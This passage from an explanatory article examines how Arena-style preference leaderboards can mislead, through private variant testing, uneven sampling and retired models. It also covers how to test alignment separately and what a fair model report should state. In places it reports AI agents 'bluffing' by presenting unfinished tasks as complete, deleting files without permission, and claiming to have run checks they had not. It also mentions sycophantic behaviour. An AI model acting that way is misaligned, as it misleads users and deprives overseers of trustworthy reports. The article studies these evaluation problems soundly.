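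Singh and colleagues simulated the same effect but reported two inconsistent gains, about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary of findings and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. If variants' scores follow a bell curve, the larger gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the smaller one about 27. Arena replied that the team had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and it estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

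Arena's estimate is plausible as an estimate of the gain from luck alone. Fifty identical variants with 3,000 votes each would produce an expected gain of about 14 points by the method used for the table. But the total gain also depends on how much the variants really differ, which neither side measured for Llama 4. Arena argues that the site benefits developers by helping them find their best model. This is fair if "best" means the one that voters prefer.

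The team also ran a small experiment on the live site. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies was statistical noise because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, since the gap was 17 points and its 95% margin was about 30. But a developer who publishes only the higher score exploits noise of this size. The 38-point gap between the different variants slightly exceeded its margin of about 34 points, so at least some of it was probably real.

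### Unequal sampling and access to data

Some developers also received far more votes and prompts than others. In the battles that Singh and colleagues collected, a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 22.0% for a model from xAI, 17.9% for one from Meta and 3.3% for one from the start-up Reka. These are maximums over several models and many days, so they overstate the usual differences, just as the best of several scores overstates a model's strength. Over the longer period, OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

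Uneven sampling does not have to bias the scores if the operator reweights the votes, as Arena does. The larger concern is that developers can learn from the prompts. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models. On average, about 20% of a month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

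To estimate how much such data could help, they trained a small Cohere model on three mixtures and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, using GPT-4o as the judge:

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge did not improve. Training on Arena-like prompts can therefore greatly raise a model's win rate on them, which is a reason to test a new model on other kinds of prompts too. Arena objected that the result doesn't show how far a model would rise with human voters, because Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a machine judge. The experiment also doesn't show that any company trained this way.

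Retired models also make it harder to compare a new model with an old one. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The share of prompts in languages other than English also rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. If the old model was retired before the new one arrived, the gap between their scores depends on indirect comparisons through other models and on votes from periods with different prompts.

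The team simulated this with four models whose strengths differed between two tasks. At first most votes were on one task, then the mix shifted towards the other. When the team removed one model halfway through, the final ranking differed from the ranking with all four models kept. Reweighting can't fully solve this, because it can only change how much existing votes count.

### What Arena disputed and what it changed

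Arena denied that it had given large companies special treatment. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit several variants if the site had capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. It also said it deliberately showed the best models more often to improve users' experience.

One disagreement was mostly about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues count 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

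The team made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy, adopts some of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Permanently publish the score of every variant tested | The developer receives the results of anonymous tests privately and can withdraw a variant |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, subject to the system's capacity |
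| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire a model for reasons such as a newer version or cheaper, better rivals |
| Choose pairings to reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Since September 2025, Arena has also marked the score of a model first tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. These later votes reduce the effect of luck. If Arena keeps the earlier votes in the calculation, adding 2,000 new votes to 1,000 earlier ones would reduce the expected gain from luck from 22 points to about 7. The label does not show how many variants the developer tried.

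The rules for early releases address the Llama 4 case more directly. A developer who wants a score before the public launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the released model.

### Comparing the new version with the old one

The best evidence that a new model beats its predecessor is direct votes between them, because scores tend to understate how lopsided votes between related models are. In one example from Bakshi and colleagues, yi-large-preview won 65% of its 229 decisive votes against yi-large, while the scores implied a 55% chance of winning.

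Estimating the win rate between the old and new models with a standard error of three percentage points takes about 260 decisive votes between them. A 95% margin of error of three points takes about 1,070. Votes against other models are no substitute, because they can leave a bias that more votes do not remove. Smaller improvements take more votes to detect. If voters prefer the new model 52% of the time, a developer needs about 3,900 decisive votes for an 80% chance of showing that it is ahead.

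The report should give ties as well as decisive votes. In Arena's older data, 44% of votes comparing two versions of the same model were ties. At that rate, a new version that wins 60% of decisive votes wins only about 34% of all votes and loses about 22%.

A developer who has chosen among several variants should also collect fresh votes after making the choice. Otherwise luck in the earlier votes will inflate the chosen variant's result in the direct comparison, just as it inflates a leaderboard score.

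### Testing conduct separately

A claim of better alignment needs tests in which pleasing the user and behaving well can lead to different answers. An honesty test can include questions that can't be answered from the information given and count how often the model invents an answer. A test of harmful compliance counts how often the model helps with dangerous requests. It should also include harmless requests that look similar, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would score perfectly. A sycophancy test can present the same question with and without a user's mistaken opinion and count how often the opinion changes the answer.

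User approval is a poor measure of alignment even when people are doing real work. In sessions with AI agents, Arena found cases in which an agent left part of a task undone but presented the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't notice may well approve. Users' approval and praise were two of the five signals in Arena's original agent ranking, so a successful bluff could count in the agent's favour on those two signals.

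*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) describes a broader test of 24 models on 904 scenarios, covering 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting correction and control) and scheming. An AI system scored the answers, and the researchers checked its scores against those of human judges. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, which suggests a general factor in alignment.

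The individual results are still useful alongside such a factor, because the factor describes differences between models, and one update can still make a generally well-behaved model more sycophantic. The accompanying leaderboard, *Behavioural AI Safety Evaluations*, sensibly lists each model's weak spot beside its overall score.

The 904 scenarios amount to about 24 per behaviour, too few for a precise estimate of each one. If a model passes 80% of 24 scenarios, the 95% margin is about 16 percentage points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sycophancy from 10% to 15%, a developer needs roughly 680 prompts for each model. Giving both versions the same prompts usually reduces that number, because differences in prompt difficulty then affect both equally.

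### What a report should contain

A reader could judge all three claims from a report with the following contents:

1. **Versions and variants.** The exact versions compared, how many variants the developer tested, and whether it chose the published one before or after seeing the votes.
2. **Opponents.** Every model in the comparison and the reason for including it.
3. **Prompts.** Where they came from, the mix of languages and tasks, and whether the developer trained on similar ones.
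4. **Judge.** Who voted, or which model judged, with which instructions and in what order it saw the answers.
5. **Votes per pair.** Decisive votes and ties for every pair, since a large total can hide pairs with almost none.
6. **Win rates.** The full table, including the direct result between the new model and its predecessor.
7. **Intervals.** Margins of error for each win rate and score, resampling whole users where possible.
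8. **Cyclic share.** The share for the whole table, beside the share that noise alone would produce with the same number of votes.
9. **Groups.** Results for languages, tasks or types of user that the developer chose in advance.
10. **Rankings.** The order under at least two methods, such as Bradley-Terry and ranked pairs.
11. **Conduct.** Separate results for honesty, harmful compliance and sycophancy, for both the new and the old version.

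The choice of judge matters especially if a developer uses its own model as the judge. A study by Arena in September 2026 found that AI judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. The developer should also check whether removing a few votes reverses the result, which can happen when two models are nearly tied.

### A statement about the three models

Suppose again that C replaces B and that each pair has 1,000 decisive votes. A misleading announcement could read:

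> Our new model, C, ranks above its predecessor, B, and beats the top-ranked model, A, head to head. It is our best-aligned model yet.

Both facts in the first sentence are true, but neither supports the second. A fair statement takes only a little more space. The group results, number of variants and conduct tests below are invented, like the win rates:

> Model C replaces model B. We chose C from four variants before this test. Users wrote the prompts and judged the answers. They preferred B to C in 60% of 1,000 decisive votes (95% interval 57–63%). B's share was 62% in English and 57% in other languages. C beat A in 55% of votes (52–58%), and A beat B in 70% (67–73%). These results form a cycle, with a cyclic share of 76%, compared with about 2% expected from noise. From best to worst, Bradley-Terry ranks the models A, C, B, while ranked pairs gives A, B, C. On 1,000 prompts of each kind,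 C complied with 3% of harmful requests and B with 5%, each gave false answers to 9% of factual questions, and C adopted users' mistaken opinions in 18% of cases and B in 12%. The 95% margins on these differences are 1.7, 2.5 and 3.1 points, respectively. We do not claim that C is better aligned overall.

A full report would add the exact versions, the number of ties and where the voters came from. Even the short statement gives readers a reason to keep using B for some purposes. C refuses harmful requests slightly more often, but it is more sycophantic and voters prefer B. Whether C is an improvement depends on how much each behavior matters for the intended use, which no rating method can determine.

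### What Arena and developers disclose

Arena discloses much of what a reader needs to check a preference claim. It publishes scores with intervals, the range of ranks each model could hold, and rankings by task and language. Since November 2025, it has also had eight leaderboards for occupational fields such as law and medicine. It also explains how it cleans the votes. It drops around 10% of them for repeated prompts and less than 4% because users tried to identify a model in the conversation. Its ranking code and a fraction of its votes are public, so outsiders can build a win-rate table and calculate a cyclic share for that part of the data.

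Its policy does not require developers to disclose how many variants they tested or what those variants scored. It also does not include a cyclic share or a second ranking by a method that handles cycles differently. Reweighting keeps scores "unbiased", as the policy claims, only for the chosen weighting of the pairs.

Arena has begun to publish measures of conduct alongside its preference rankings. In July 2026, it launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as votes. Arena's Alignment Index, released in October, compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. Arena reported that alignment was improving across generations, but that even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not. Arena's *Product Changelog* lists the three signals behind the index as unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. A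 good result is therefore weak evidence about sycophancy in ordinary conversation or compliance with harmful requests.

Developers' disclosures have not always covered smaller updates. In 2025, OpenAI said that it described its safety tests for big new launches in system cards, which are public reports on a model's capabilities and risks. It did not announce the sycophantic update in advance because it expected the update to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to explain known limitations when it announced future incremental updates.

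The blogger fargento found no standard alignment figure for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and complains in *The missing column* that alignment results remain hard to compare between companies. The blogger calls on developers to feature one easily understood number in their announcements. Common tests would make comparison easier, but a single number could hide a rise in sycophancy if harmful compliance fell at the same time, as an average of C's results would.
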